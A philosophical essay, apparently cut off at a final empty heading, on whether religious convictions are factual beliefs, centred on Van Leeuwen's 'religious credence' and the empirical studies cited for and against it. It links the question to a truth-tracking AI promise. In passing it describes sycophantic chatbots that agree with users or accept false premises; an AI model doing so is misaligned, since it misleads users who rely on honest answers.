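# Are Religious Convictions Factual Beliefs? The Debate and Its Meaning for Truth-Tracking AI

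## Belief, truth-tracking and the promise in question

Sam, a devout Christian, believes Jesus is alive. Jennifer believes Margaret Thatcher is alive because she missed the news of the former British prime minister's death in April 2013. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether "believes" describes the same state of mind in both cases. Some hold that a religious conviction is an ordinary belief about an unusual subject, while others hold that a believer's mind handles doctrine differently from news.

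In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen (2014) compares the two sentences and argues that they describe two different mental states. In his account, Jennifer sorts famous leaders into the living and the dead in a matter-of-fact way, while Sam holds his conviction with reverence and makes it part of who he is. Van Leeuwen compares the word "belief" to "jade", which people used for centuries for what chemists now know are two minerals.

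The question also matters in practice, because people increasingly take their questions to AI systems. Some who think about the future of these systems hope for an AI that reports the truth on disputed topics, whoever is asking. A believer might want to know whether such an AI would agree with him. We cannot say what its answer would mean to him without first knowing what sort of thing his conviction is.

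### Content and attitude

The dispute depends on separating a mental state's content, which is how it represents the world as being, from its attitude, which is how the mind holds and uses that content. Van Leeuwen uses the example of the claim that coffee is acidic. Bob believes it, while Ann only hypothesises it. The content is the same but their attitudes differ, and the difference could show in what they do next. Bob, who has a bad stomach, orders tea, and Ann buys litmus paper. Greg, who believes that coffee is alkaline, shares Bob's attitude but has a contrary content. Content and attitude therefore vary independently, so a complete list of the contents in Ann's head would not show which she believes, which she is testing and which come from a novel she is reading.

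Van Leeuwen defines an attitude by its functional role, the job a state does in the mind. A part is a brake because it slows the wheel, whatever it is made of. Similarly, a state counts as a belief, a hypothesis or an imagining because of how people come to hold and revise it and what it leads them to think and do. These roles can overlap a good deal. For example, someone testing a hypothesis and someone who believes it may both use litmus paper.

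Under a definition like this, we would have to observe Sam's behavior to tell which attitude he has, because neither his sincerity nor his choice of verb settles it. We would need to know whether he relies on the conviction at the office as well as in church, what he infers from it, and what would make him drop it. A large part of the philosophical question therefore becomes empirical.

It also leaves open the possibility that Sam and Jennifer have the same attitude, and that the contents of their beliefs differ more than the shared word "alive" suggests. Jennifer thinks Thatcher is breathing, has a postal address and could answer a letter. Few Christians think anything like that about Jesus. If Sam never looks up Jesus's address, the reason may be what he believes rather than how he believes it. Anyone who wants to explain a difference in behaviour by a difference in attitude has to rule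 this out first.

### Degrees of confidence

A person's degree of confidence in a claim is a number from 0 to 1 for how probable they take it to be, where 0 means they are certain it is false and 1 means they are certain it is true. Updating means changing that number in response to evidence, and Bayes' theorem is probability theory's rule for doing so.

Suppose Jennifer knows that Thatcher is old and frail, and is 0.9 confident that Thatcher has lived through the week. She then sees the flag on the town hall at half-mast. Suppose the town lowers its flag in 90 out of 100 weeks in which a former prime minister dies, and for some other reason in 5 out of 100 weeks in which none does. Out of 1,000 weeks that began like this one, Thatcher would live through 900, and the flag would come down in 45 of them. She would die in the other 100, and the flag would come down in 90 of those. Thatcher is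 alive in only 45 of the 135 weeks with a lowered flag, so Jennifer's confidence should drop from 0.9 to about 0.33. The flag alone justifies this change because the town is much more likely to lower it if Thatcher has died.

People are often more or less confident in a claim than the evidence supports. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, the researcher Carl Shulman described a claim that can most reasonably be given a 70% probability. Someone who finds the claim convenient talks and reasons as though the probability were 100%, while opponents push it towards 0%. Shulman hopes AI can give people unbiased estimates on such questions that they could act on.

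Some attitudes do not involve a degree of confidence that evidence can change. A reader can still imagine Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street after learning that no such detective lived there. The disagreement about Sam is over whether his conviction is the kind of state that a lowered flag, or its religious equivalent, would be expected to change at all, not over how sure he is, since he may be far surer than Jennifer.

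### Tracking the truth

A person can be right by luck, and philosophers have long wanted to say what more knowledge takes. On the traditional account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets it out, a person knows a claim if the claim is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. Robert Nozick, in his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, kept truth and belief and put two "if" conditions in the place of justification. For a claim *p* that someone believes:

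- if *p* were false, the person would not believe *p*;
- if *p* were true, the person would believe *p*.

Philosophers call the first condition sensitivity and the second adherence. Nozick spelled them out with possible worlds, which are ways things might have gone. Sensitivity requires that the person not believe *p* in the worlds most like ours where *p* is false. Adherence requires that the person still believe *p* in the nearby worlds where *p* is true.

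Jennifer's case shows why the first condition is worth having. In March 2013, Thatcher was still alive and Jennifer's belief was true, but it failed the condition even then. If Thatcher had died that month, Jennifer would have kept her belief, because she was not reading the news.

As a definition of knowledge, the proposal has a well-known flaw. A person can count as knowing "*p* and *q*" without counting as knowing *q*. Jonathan Wolff (1998) describes this problem in *Philosophical Explanations*, an encyclopedia entry on Nozick's book. Let *p* be "the kettle is on" and *q* be "I am not in a perfectly realistic dream". In the nearest world where "*p* and *q*" is false, the kettle is off, and I would notice. But in the nearest world where *q* is false, I am dreaming and would notice nothing. Nozick pointed this out himself, and many philosophers took it as a refutation.

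The flaw matters less if one uses the conditions to test a source's reliability rather than to define knowledge. But one must still test each claim separately. A creed combines many claims, and an AI could track the creed as a whole while failing to track one of the claims in it.

The conditions can be applied to an AI by replacing "believe" with "assert", which avoids the question of whether an AI believes anything. An AI tracks the truth about a claim if it would assert the claim if it were true and would not assert it if it were false. An AI trained to recite one church's catechism meets the adherence condition for every true doctrine in the catechism but fails the sensitivity condition for all of them, since it would recite the same words if the doctrines were false. Even if all its answers were correct, they would not be evidence for the doctrines. An AI that declines every religious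 question meets the sensitivity condition, because it never asserts a false doctrine, but fails the adherence condition, because it never asserts a true one.

Nobody can observe the possible worlds in which a claim is false, so developers would have to test for tracking indirectly. For example, they could ask an AI questions whose answers they know but the AI has never seen. Lukas Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, a list of proposals for a world in which very powerful AI arrives soon, notes that developers can control what an AI has seen far better than anyone can control what a human has seen. Shulman proposes giving an AI only the data available in 1900 and seeing whether its methods lead it towards quantum mechanics. Both hope to then use methods that pass such tests on questions with no known answers. For religious claims, almost everything depends on this last step, because there are no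 settled cases about resurrections on which an AI could show a good record.

The sensitivity condition also may not apply to belief in God's existence. Many theologians hold that God exists necessarily. If they are right, there is no possible world in which "God exists" is false, and so no case in which to test whether people would still believe it. The condition works better for claims about events, such as the claim that a particular man rose from the dead.

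### The promise

Suppose a company built an AI that met both conditions over a wide range of questions. The company could then make the same promise to every user, whatever their opinions: "This AI will agree with you if you're right." This states the assurance in general form and is not any particular person's slogan, though several writers have come close to the idea.

Truth-tracking contrasts with sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The University of Toronto's *Why ChatGPT always agrees with us and why it matters* describes a chatbot's agreement as a prediction of what a helpful reply looks like, not an affirmation that the user is right. Leading questions can trigger sycophancy. Whitworth University's *The Echo Chamber of AI Companionship* includes one that treats it as common knowledge that some people are perfectly healthy on less than five hours' sleep,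 then asks for the benefits of sleeping so little. An honest chatbot would correct the premise instead of listing benefits as a sycophantic one does.

Taken literally, though, the promise could be kept by a sycophantic AI, since an AI that always agrees with you will agree with you if you're right. The wording covers only adherence. To rule out flattery, it would also have to say that the AI will not agree with you if you're wrong. Anyone who hears the promise as an assurance of honesty is adding "and only if" to it.

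A sycophantic AI's assertions depend on the user's opinion rather than the facts, while a truth-tracking AI's depend on the facts, whatever the user thinks. For example, Christians hold that Jesus died on the cross, and most Muslims read the Qur'an as denying it. A sycophantic AI tells the Christian that he did and the Muslim that he did not. A truth-tracking AI gives them both the same answer, even though one of them will dislike it.

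Both would welcome the promise beforehand because each expects to win. If the Christian is 0.95 confident that the crucifixion happened and the Muslim is 0.95 confident that it did not, each should think it very likely that a truth-tracking AI will agree with him. Their probabilities add up to 1.9, which is too high because the AI cannot agree with both, but each can accept the promise without considering the other's confidence.

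*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2004) bases a proposal about values on much the same attraction. Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Some people would rather the AI followed a particular moral code. He replies that if any open-minded listener would have to accept that code, the process would arrive at it anyway. If the Pnakotic Manuscripts, a fictional scripture from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, really are the source of all goodness, then "you're covered". He then imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are writing such an AI and ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew with the same job. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be useless, because he would never do it. So they tell him to extrapolate the wishes of all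 humanity, expecting that everyone will eventually see the light of Islam. Yudkowsky can accept that advice while expecting a quite different result. He admits that ignorance helps here, because he would not want the programmers to preview the outcome, find that everybody ends up an atheist, and be tempted to meddle.

In his interview, Shulman gives a version of the promise that concerns assertions. He predicts that if people of every party, country and religion train AIs to predict the world accurately, and then use the same techniques to read off what those AIs represent as true, the AIs will all give the same answer. He compares this to scientists of different faiths arriving at the same dates for the dinosaurs. A bystander who cannot check the technology could still notice that rivals who built their own systems got matching results. Shulman expects that no political, philosophical or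 religious system will come through unscathed.

Finnveden, who credits Shulman with many of his ideas, argues that people may be willing to agree that an AI-based method is reliable now, while nobody knows which side it will favour on many controversies. Once the answers are out, those who dislike them will have a reason to deny that the method is reliable.

All this is conjecture about how people would react. Finnveden proposes surveying different groups about what would make them trust an AI, which suggests how little anyone knows about it. Shulman gives mixed evidence about existing demand. Hardly anyone wants a service that announces it will lie to keep them loyal to their party or religion, and even the Soviet party newspaper was named *Pravda*, "truth". Yet where people can choose their media, they seem to prefer outlets that affirm what they already think.

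The promise has a different gap when the user is Sam. Suppose he asks, "Since Jesus is alive, what does he want me to do about my job?" Like the question about sleep, this one assumes a premise before making a request. If Sam holds the premise as Jennifer holds hers about Thatcher, then an AI that goes along with it without regard to whether it is true is being sycophantic, and the promise applies to exactly his state of mind. If he holds it in some other way, going along may be no more dishonest than discussing Holmes's lodgings with a reader of the stories, and judging whether the premise is true may answer a question he didn't ask. Telling Sam that an AI will agree with him if he's right seems to assume that his conviction is a claim about how things are, and that assumption may be wrong.

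## Van Leeuwen's case that religious credence is a separate attitude

Anyone who denies that Sam believes in the ordinary way must explain what he does instead. Van Leeuwen starts outside religion, by asking how believing you are a famous actor differs from only imagining it. On the standard account of belief, which comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, beliefs lead people to do what would satisfy their desires if the beliefs were true. For example, someone who wants coffee and believes there is a shop two blocks up walks two blocks. But imagining can lead people to act in the same way. Benny's mother is away, so he imagines that his teddy bear is her, and he hugs the bear because he wants to hug his mother.

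So we need further features to tell belief apart from imagining. Van Leeuwen proposed three in his 2014 paper, and his 2023 book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, lists four. Much of his evidence for them comes from experiments on children's pretend play. He sets them out before asking whether religious convictions have them.

### The marks of factual belief

In 1996 the psychologists Golomb and Kuersten had adults go on pretend picnics with children, using a piece of play-dough as a cookie. During the game, the adult took a real bite out of it. The children were surprised, and some looked alarmed. A child who had confused the game with reality should not have found the bite odd, since people do bite cookies. The children had evidently known that it was play-dough even while they were treating it as food.

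Van Leeuwen takes this as a case of setting independence. An attitude is setting-independent if it guides behaviour in every practical setting where its content is relevant. Your beliefs about Napoleon don't affect how you order a pizza, because they are normally irrelevant to it, but you will use them if the pizzeria offers a discount for Napoleon trivia. Someone who has been imagining that he *is* Napoleon will not offer that as an answer, although it is just as relevant. Similarly, an assumption made for the sake of argument stops guiding what you say when the argument ends, and a hypothesis may stop guiding you when you leave the laboratory. Van Leeuwen calls imaginings, assumptions and hypotheses of this kind "secondary cognitive attitudes".

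The second mark is cognitive governance. Factual beliefs supply the background for inferences within imagining, but imaginings do not supply it for inferences among factual beliefs. If you imagine Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat, you will probably imagine it sinking, though logic alone doesn't require that, because you already believe that the statue is marble and that marble sinks. But you do not end up believing that the *David* is at the bottom of the sea. If imaginings did supply the background for inferences among factual beliefs, people would confuse fiction with reality every time they read a novel.

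Harris and Kavanaugh found this kind of governance in young children in 1993. They had a toy bear "pour" pretend milk and then asked the children to dry the wet part of the floor. The floor was dry and nobody had pointed to a spot, but the children reliably wiped the patch directly below where the bear had poured. They must have used what they knew about falling liquids to work out where the imaginary puddle was. Van Leeuwen thinks factual beliefs govern hypotheses in the same way, but he says he knows of no experiments on this and argues from reflection instead.

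Evidential vulnerability is the hardest of the marks to define, because evidence reaches most beliefs indirectly. Van Leeuwen's definition is recursive, meaning that it starts with a simple case and then extends itself:

1. An attitude is evidentially vulnerable if it tends to disappear, without the person choosing this, when it conflicts with what the person perceives or when the person realises that it leads to a contradiction.
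2. An attitude is also evidentially vulnerable if it tends to disappear, again without choice, when it contradicts or fails to fit with other attitudes that are evidentially vulnerable.
3. Nothing else is evidentially vulnerable.

Suppose you believe that your bike is in the garage and that Bryan isn't using it. You look in the garage and the bike is gone. You lose the first belief at once, by clause 1. You haven't seen Bryan, but your belief about him no longer fits with what you now believe about the bike, so you may lose it too, by clause 2. Jennifer's belief about Thatcher is of this second kind. She will never see for herself that Thatcher is dead, but she can see a newspaper that reports it. The mention of contradictions in clause 1 covers mathematical beliefs, which perception doesn't bear on. The mention of choice excludes hypotheses, since a scientist who sees a bad result can choose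 to drop the hypothesis or keep working with it for another month.

According to Van Leeuwen, a 2012 experiment by Kim and colleagues with children aged three and five illustrates both clauses. A toy lion and a toy rhino named familiar objects, and one of them repeatedly got the names wrong. To notice the errors, a child had to reject a label because it clashed with what she saw. Then one of the two characters gave made-up names to unfamiliar objects, grouping together things that looked different. Children were more likely to follow the names over appearances if that speaker had been accurate before, so evidence about the speaker changed what they concluded about the objects.

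An attitude with all three marks is useful in practice. A person who believes the path is clear should stop believing it when he sees a ditch. The ditch is still there when he is playing at pirates, so the corrected belief should stay active during the game and shape what he imagines the pirates can do.

The book makes involuntariness a fourth mark of factual belief, where the 2014 paper had included it only in the definition of evidential vulnerability. Eric Schwitzgebel, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example that if you look in the fridge and see beer, you can't help believing it's there. A religious credence, by contrast, is in some sense chosen. When Van Leeuwen asked a recent convert to Christianity why he had taken up his new beliefs, the man answered, "I wanted that as part of my life."

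Van Leeuwen connects this to effort in *Working for Faith* (2019), a post he wrote for Philosophy Talk after appearing on the radio programme. One of the hosts had objected, with Kierkegaard in mind, that true faith is demanding, not a once-a-week thing. Van Leeuwen replied that the demands support his view, because it is easy to act consistently on the belief that gravity exists, while even very devout people have to work at acting as if God exists. This argument seems weaker than the others, because people who are sure that smoking kills also find it hard to act accordingly. Van Leeuwen would call that a problem of motivation that leaves the belief intact, but a believer who finds it hard to act on a doctrine could have the same problem.

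### The marks of religious credence

If Sam's conviction lacks these marks, that shows only that it isn't a factual belief. Hypotheses and daydreams lack them too, but Sam is neither testing a theory nor daydreaming. So Van Leeuwen gives religious credence three marks of its own.

Religious credence has what Van Leeuwen calls perceived normative orientation, meaning that people see an action as virtuous because the credence guides it. In many traditions people hold that their ancestors want choice meat, so they ceremoniously slaughter an animal to show that the meat is for the ancestors, and then eat it themselves. They get a meal and perhaps some social standing, but they also feel that they have done right or avoided something bad. Jennifer feels nothing like this when she acts on her belief about Thatcher. Van Leeuwen says "perceived" because he isn't claiming that such actions are in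 fact good.

Religious credences are also open to free elaboration, which means that people build on them imaginatively in ways that no rational inference supports. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer describes religious specialists among the Kwaio of the Solomon Islands who improvise new details about the ancestors they revere. Factual beliefs don't grow like this. Van Leeuwen believes that there are almonds in his cupboard, but he doesn't come to believe that there are cashews too just because nothing rules them out. His other example of free elaboration is a 1741 sermon in which the colonial preacher Jonathan Edwards declared that God was angrier with many living people, including some in the congregation, than with many already in hell. Nothing in the Bible entails this, but Edwards may have thought that it followed from his other views about sin, which would make it an inference from debatable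 premises rather than an improvisation.

The last mark is vulnerability to special authority. A religious credence tends to disappear when the person sees that it contradicts someone whom the community has set apart, such as a priest, shaman or guru, and it disappears because of who the speaker is. New credences also tend to come from such authorities. Ordinary experts change minds too, but they lose their authority for different reasons. A church may fire its pastor for an affair, while a company would be unlikely to fire its computer consultant for one. Van Leeuwen's field example comes from the sociologist Romy Sauvayre's research on people who had left cults. They could put up with a guru's factual mistakes, but most left after a conflict over values.

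### Two maps

Van Leeuwen pictures the mind of a typical believer as holding two maps. The first consists of factual beliefs, and the believer uses it all the time. The second consists of religious credences and lies over the first, so that ordinary people, places and objects also appear as holy or sinful. A Catholic taking communion represents the wafer as a wafer on the first map and as the flesh of Jesus on the second, and she uses both maps at once.

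Pretending has this structure too. A child for whom the sofa is a spaceship steers it through space and also climbs onto it without falling off, because she still believes it's a sofa. Van Leeuwen, in *The Factual Belief Fallacy*, finds something similar in Cheryl Townsend Gilkes's 1980 account of services in Black American churches, where worshippers seem to lose control of their bodies to the Holy Spirit. Gilkes had never seen an episode continue past the final hymn and the recessional. Van Leeuwen argues that the worshippers must have kept track of their surroundings throughout to stop at the right moment. That seems right, but it doesn't settle what they think had happened to them, because someone who held as a plain fact that the Spirit comes during worship and leaves when worship ends would behave the same way.

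Van Leeuwen's first thesis is that people process many religious convictions differently from factual beliefs. He separates this from a second thesis, which he admits is more controversial, that the differences are largely those between make-believe and factual belief, so that religious practice is psychologically a form of make-believe. One could accept the first thesis and reject the second. Even in the second, he distinguishes religion from a trivial game. Holding that Jesus is God, or that he was a great prophet, makes people Christians or Muslims and gives their lives direction, which pretending that a sofa is a spaceship does not.

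Van Leeuwen thinks religious credence exists to mark group identity. If the evidence compelled everybody to accept that God is a trinity, professing it would not show which group you belonged to. A strange or poorly supported doctrine marks membership better, but only if people don't drop it whenever they meet contrary evidence. Van Leeuwen (2026), summarising *Religion as Make-Believe*, therefore calls resistance to evidence a bug in factual belief but a feature of religious credence. Since the attitude serves to mark identity, its content need not mention gods. "Anything can be sacralized," he writes, and he thinks this has happened to some people's views on climate change.

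Van Leeuwen also uses identity to answer the objection that believers rely on their convictions all the time. Asking a believer whether she is acting on her faith tests her identity, and such a test is one of the settings that activate religious credence. He compares asking her to opening a refrigerator to see whether the light is always on. The point is fair, but it also protects the theory from much contrary evidence, because both sides would expect a believer to bring up her faith whenever someone checks. Useful studies have to observe people who don't feel that anyone is questioning their commitment.

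He argues similarly that martyrdom is evidence against factual belief, though dying for a doctrine seems to show belief in it. If you had to choose between death and denying that leaves grow on plants, you would deny it, so a martyr's refusal to deny a doctrine suggests that he holds it in some other way. This argument works only if nothing in the doctrine explains the refusal, and a man who believes as a matter of fact that God punishes those who deny him has an excellent reason to refuse.

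### Overlooked beliefs

Several critics reply that ordinary beliefs work just like religious ones. Maarten Boudry and Jerry Coyne point out that most people only partly understand recessions and quantum mechanics and defer to experts for the details, much as Catholics defer to theologians about the Trinity. Neil Levy notes that adults who studied mechanics at college often go back to naive physics when they predict how things will move, so their scientific beliefs also guide them in some settings but not others.

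Van Leeuwen thinks these critics commit the Factual Belief Fallacy, which means drawing a conclusion about people's minds that looks sound only because it ignores their many true and relevant factual beliefs. He introduces the fallacy through Ty, a student who doubted that true beliefs are valuable. Ty imagined a banker who is always late and would be better off falsely believing that a 3:15 meeting starts at 3:00. But the false belief helps only because the banker also has true beliefs about what a clock is, which room the meeting is in and where he works. Ty overlooked these beliefs because they are so obvious. Van Leeuwen's friend Dirk, an Anglican minister, also overlooked an obvious belief of his own. When Van Leeuwen remarked that Dirk believed there was a copper beech in his garden, Dirk objected, "That's not a belief. That's a fact!"

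Van Leeuwen argues that Boudry, Coyne and Levy picked their examples from the beliefs that people notice, which tend to be the difficult ones. A worker may have only a vague idea of what a recession is but be quite clear that she hasn't had a raise in four years. Only the belief about her pay is a factual belief in his sense.

Levy's example also confuses two ways a state can stop guiding action. Van Leeuwen borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system does when it works properly, and performance errors. Someone who has studied mechanics but falls back on naive physics makes a performance error, whereas Bridget, an actress playing Lady Macbeth tonight, makes no error when she answers to "Bridget" in a coffee shop, because imaginings are supposed to switch off outside the theatre. Van Leeuwen thinks religious credences are supposed to switch off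 too. If they switched off by mistake, it would be hard to explain why believers are so good at turning them on and off at the right times.

This reply restricts factual belief to plain and familiar matters, so it also excludes many convictions that have nothing to do with religion. Van Leeuwen accepts this, and in 2014 he listed political, theoretical and metaphysical "beliefs" as candidates for separate treatment. But then the contrast between "Jesus is alive" and "dogs have noses" may be one between large, remote questions and small, close ones. To show that religion involves a separate attitude, Van Leeuwen would have to compare Sam's religious conviction with Sam's other views, on inflation or the Big Bang as well as on dogs.

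### What the theory leaves room for

Van Leeuwen allows for attitudes that are neither factual beliefs nor religious credences. He treats each of the two as a cluster of marks that tend to occur together, but an attitude can have some of those marks without the others. Our intuitive sense of how objects move is a mixed case, because it guides us in every setting and governs what we imagine, yet education hardly changes it. Another is what he calls extremist credence, which resists evidence as religious credence does but guides a person in every setting. He suspects that nobody has it in a pure form.

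Van Leeuwen objects to extremist credence on principle. He argues that the more widely an attitude influences thought and action, the more open to evidence it should be, which he calls the Principle of Balance. Under his Principle of Immunity, nobody should criticise an attitude for lacking evidence if it guides behaviour only in its appropriate setting and doesn't govern other attitudes. He admits that he hasn't yet said what counts as "appropriate", and most of the disagreement would be about that. If a woman prays for her sick child and also calls the doctor, her conviction seems to fall under Immunity. It is less clear whether it still does if she votes on the basis of it.

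Some believers do hold doctrine as factual belief. In *Between Fakers and Fanatics*, Van Leeuwen gives the example of Joan of Arc, who as far as anyone can tell regarded her voices the same way she regarded her baker's voice. He puts clergy who have become atheists, whom the philosopher Daniel Dennett studied, at the other extreme. They still perform in church, and typically find the pretence very stressful. Suppose a friend, Sarah, sincerely says that demons torment people. If "believes" and "imagines" were the only words available, we would have to class her with Joan or with the atheist clergy, and she seems to belong with neither. Religious credence is meant to describe sincere people like her.

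Attitude and content vary independently, so a person who says "It's a fact that Jesus was born of a virgin" may be expressing a religious credence whose content includes the word "fact". A history student who has misread his textbook may factually believe that Mao's policies caused no famine, and he will change his mind when he rereads the page. A committed Maoist may hold the same content as a credence.

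Van Leeuwen's view differs from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's view that science and religion deal with separate domains and so cannot contradict each other. Gould's claim was about contents, and Van Leeuwen thinks it is false because most religions describe the world as well as telling people how to live. A credence that the Earth is young contradicts a factual belief that it is old, even if one person has both. Religious credences can therefore be true or false, like anything else with content, and calling Sam's conviction a credence leaves open whether Jesus is alive. It does raise the question of whether the conviction's truth matters to what Sam is doing with it, which Van Leeuwen says no one can currently answer with confidence.

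### The argument in steps

Put as premises, the case runs roughly as follows:

1. Factual beliefs differ from imaginings, hypotheses and similar attitudes because they guide action in every relevant setting, govern other attitudes and give way involuntarily to evidence.
2. Many religious convictions lack these marks.
3. Unusual content, low confidence and mental slips do not explain why they lack them.
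4. These convictions also have marks that imaginings and hypotheses lack: normative orientation and vulnerability to special authority.
5. So many believers have a separate attitude, religious credence, which is neither factual belief nor ordinary imagining.

Step 4 omits free elaboration because imaginings have it too. Free elaboration helps distinguish religious credence from factual belief, but not from make-believe.

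The experiments with play-dough and pretend milk support the first premise but are not evidence about religion. Van Leeuwen supports the second premise partly with studies of how setting affects what people think and do. The Vezo of Madagascar, for example, ascribe more mental life to the dead in a ritual context than in a medical one, and other studies describe people who behave differently on Sundays. Research on failed prophecies and on leaving cults bears on whether people give up religious convictions when evidence contradicts them.

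Van Leeuwen's evidence on the last point, governance, is thin. In a 1996 study, Barrett and Keil gave people from several religions short stories in which God helps more than one person. The stories didn't say whether God did this all at once or one at a time. Participants later tended to remember God finishing with one person before turning to the next, although their religions teach that God is all-powerful and everywhere. The doctrine had not governed what they imagined. But Van Leeuwen himself explains this by saying that intuitions about how agents behave overrode the doctrine, and intuitions also override factual beliefs, such as those about physics.

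Van Leeuwen takes an example from fieldwork on the Itza', a Maya people who hold that some humans turn into animals. The anthropologist Scott Atran reports that they don't worry about whether the animal they are eating used to be a person. This would be odd if they factually believed in the transformations, though less odd if they thought the transformations were very rare.

A third case is Marcus Ross, a creationist who held that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old and earned a doctorate in geoscience with a dissertation on marine reptiles that died out 65 million years ago. Van Leeuwen infers that Ross's religious convictions did not govern his scientific hypotheses. One could as easily infer that Ross believed the Earth was young and accepted the 65-million-year date for the purposes of the dissertation.

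Most critics dispute the third premise. In *A Failed Reactivation of Enlightenment Criticism of Religion by Van Leeuwen*, Szocik holds that the two kinds of state differ in content, not attitude. Schwitzgebel suggests that much of the wavering Van Leeuwen describes could be ordinary belief held with about 75% confidence, since someone that confident that prayer works would still sensibly see a doctor. He also asks why believers feel they must reconcile Genesis with geology if the two belong to different attitudes, when nobody feels the need to reconcile geology with a novel. If believers do feel this need, it counts directly against Van Leeuwen's conclusion.

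Premise 4 has had less attention. Van Leeuwen supports it mainly with anthropology and history, but it also needs studies showing that people's firm non-religious convictions lack the same features. Studies of how people use "think" and "believe" are only indirect evidence about the conclusion, because speakers can use different words where there is no psychological difference, or miss a real difference, as they did when they called two minerals "jade". A finding that most believers resemble Joan of Arc would not refute Van Leeuwen, who claims only that the attitude exists and is widespread, but it would make his theory a poor guide to what Sam has in mind.

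## Does religious conviction depend on the setting?

Setting independence means that a belief guides action wherever it is relevant. Of the marks of factual belief, it is the easiest for an outsider to observe. If Sam relies on his conviction in church but ignores it at the office, an observer could see the difference. Van Leeuwen thinks researchers have found believers doing much the same in places from Madagascar to Morocco. Neil Levy agrees that believers often fail to act on what they profess, but he thinks people also often fail to act on their beliefs about physics.

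### What the dead can do

The Vezo live on the west coast of Madagascar, mostly by fishing, and take their dead relatives into account in much of what they do. In *Understanding Mortality and the Life of the Ancestors in Rural Madagascar*, Astuti and Harris (2008) asked 56 children aged 8 to 17 and 46 adults in one village what a dead man can still do. Half first heard about Rampy, who caught malaria, had four injections in hospital and died three days later. The other half heard about Rapeto, whose grandchildren often dream of him and whose family had finished the work on his tomb. Everyone then answered 14 yes-or-no questions about the man in the story. Seven were about his body, such as whether his heart beats, and seven were about his mind, such as whether he misses his children.

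After the hospital story, people said on average that 12.1 of the 14 abilities had stopped, compared with 9.9 after the tomb story. The gap was widest in the share of people who said that all 14 had stopped, which was 46% of children and 35% of adults after the hospital story, but only 4% and 17% after the tomb story. Adults were more likely than children to think that the dead man's mind still worked, and ignorance of biology can't explain that. In a second study, Vezo seven-year-olds already said that nearly everything stops at death, for both a man and a bird.

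Van Leeuwen opens his 2014 paper with this result. He infers that a ritual setting activates a special class of beliefs in the Vezo that mostly don't guide their behaviour elsewhere. But nobody in the experiment was in a ritual setting. Astuti interviewed all the participants in the same village and varied only the story. Each person heard just one story, so we don't see anyone give two different answers. Astuti also recorded only what people said about a fictional man, whereas setting independence is about what people do.

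The questions were also ambiguous. Astuti and Harris left people free to take "Does he hear when people talk?" as a question about a corpse or about a spirit. Most Vezo adults hold that a person's *fanahy*, roughly the spirit, leaves the body for good at death. Someone who holds this as a plain fact could say, without contradiction, that Rampy hears nothing and Rapeto hears quite well. The same goes for what the Vezo do at funerals. They wash the body in cold water and yank at its tangled hair, because it can't feel anything. Then, before the coffin goes to the cemetery, they order the dead woman's children to look at her and never to call her name again. This would be odd if they had a single belief about the dead, but they may well have one belief about the body and another about the spirit.

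Outside the experiment, Vezo convictions about the ancestors affect much more than ritual. Vezo avoid certain foods because of the ancestors and expect to fall ill if they eat these foods. They also tell the ancestors before they set out on a journey or build a house, to avoid awkward questions. These convictions are therefore not confined to one setting. Van Leeuwen could reply that each of these acts is a small ritual, but then almost anything a person does because of a religious conviction would count as happening in a religious setting, and the theory would be very hard to test.

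Astuti and Harris conclude, more modestly, that researchers should ask when an idea of death is active rather than whether the Vezo believe in ancestors. In *Ancestors and the afterlife*, Astuti adds that the Vezo disagree among themselves and that not all of them think the spirit survives. Some of the adults who said that everything stops may have believed it.

### Priests, doctors and grandmothers

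Harris and Giménez had found a similar pattern in 2005 among 7- and 11-year-olds at secular schools in Madrid. The children heard either a doctor or a priest talk to a child about a dead grandparent. Those who heard the priest were more likely to say that some abilities continue after death. The 11-year-olds separated the two ways of thinking about death more sharply than the 7-year-olds did.

Watson-Jones, Busch and colleagues (2016), in *Does the Body Survive Death?*, found a much larger difference in a study of 228 people aged 7 to 70, half of them in Austin, Texas, and half on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu. After a story in which a man has a stroke and dies in hospital, people said on average that about one in seven of his abilities still worked. After a story about his funeral, the average was more than three in seven.

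However, the funeral story ended by saying that David was now with God, and each question after it began "Now that David is with God". Anyone who accepts that premise for the sake of the question has more or less accepted that David still exists. One American said that maybe David would use his legs to walk around "if legs were still a thing in the afterlife", which is how people answer when they are supposing something, whatever they believe.

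The answers from Tanna also followed local doctrine closely. After the funeral story, people there thought that more of David's bodily abilities than his mental ones still worked (4.0 out of 7 against 3.0), while Texans thought the reverse. Almost everyone in the Tanna sample was Presbyterian. Watson-Jones and colleagues had expected them to say that bodily abilities continue, because converts there tend to read the Bible literally and it promises a resurrection of the body.

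The largest test is *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, in which Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues, including Levy, studied 10,195 adults in 24 countries. Unlike earlier researchers, they fixed their hypotheses in advance. In their story, Bill's grandmother dies, and either a doctor tells him that she is dead or a priest tells him that she is with God. (Local collaborators replaced the priest with a rabbi or an imam where that made sense.) Participants then judged whether she still had six capacities, including being able to feel hungry and to love Bill.

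The priest's version raised the share of "yes" answers by about 10 percentage points, and Morocco was the only country where the effect was unclear. Participants' own religiosity made a much larger difference. The most devout were about 46 points more likely than the least devout to say that an ability continues. Hoogeveen and colleagues found no substantial evidence that the priest's version affected religious people more than others. This is a problem for the view that the religious story activates a religious attitude, because the story should then have little effect on people who lack one, whereas atheists can go along with a story's premise as easily as Catholics can.

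One result looks better for Van Leeuwen. About 19% of participants said they believed in an afterlife but judged that all six of the grandmother's abilities had stopped, including her love for Bill. They seem to have professed a doctrine without drawing the obvious inference from it. But anyone who scored above the bottom of a seven-point scale counted as a believer, so some of them may have been nearly sure there is no afterlife.

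### Sundays, the call to prayer and reminders

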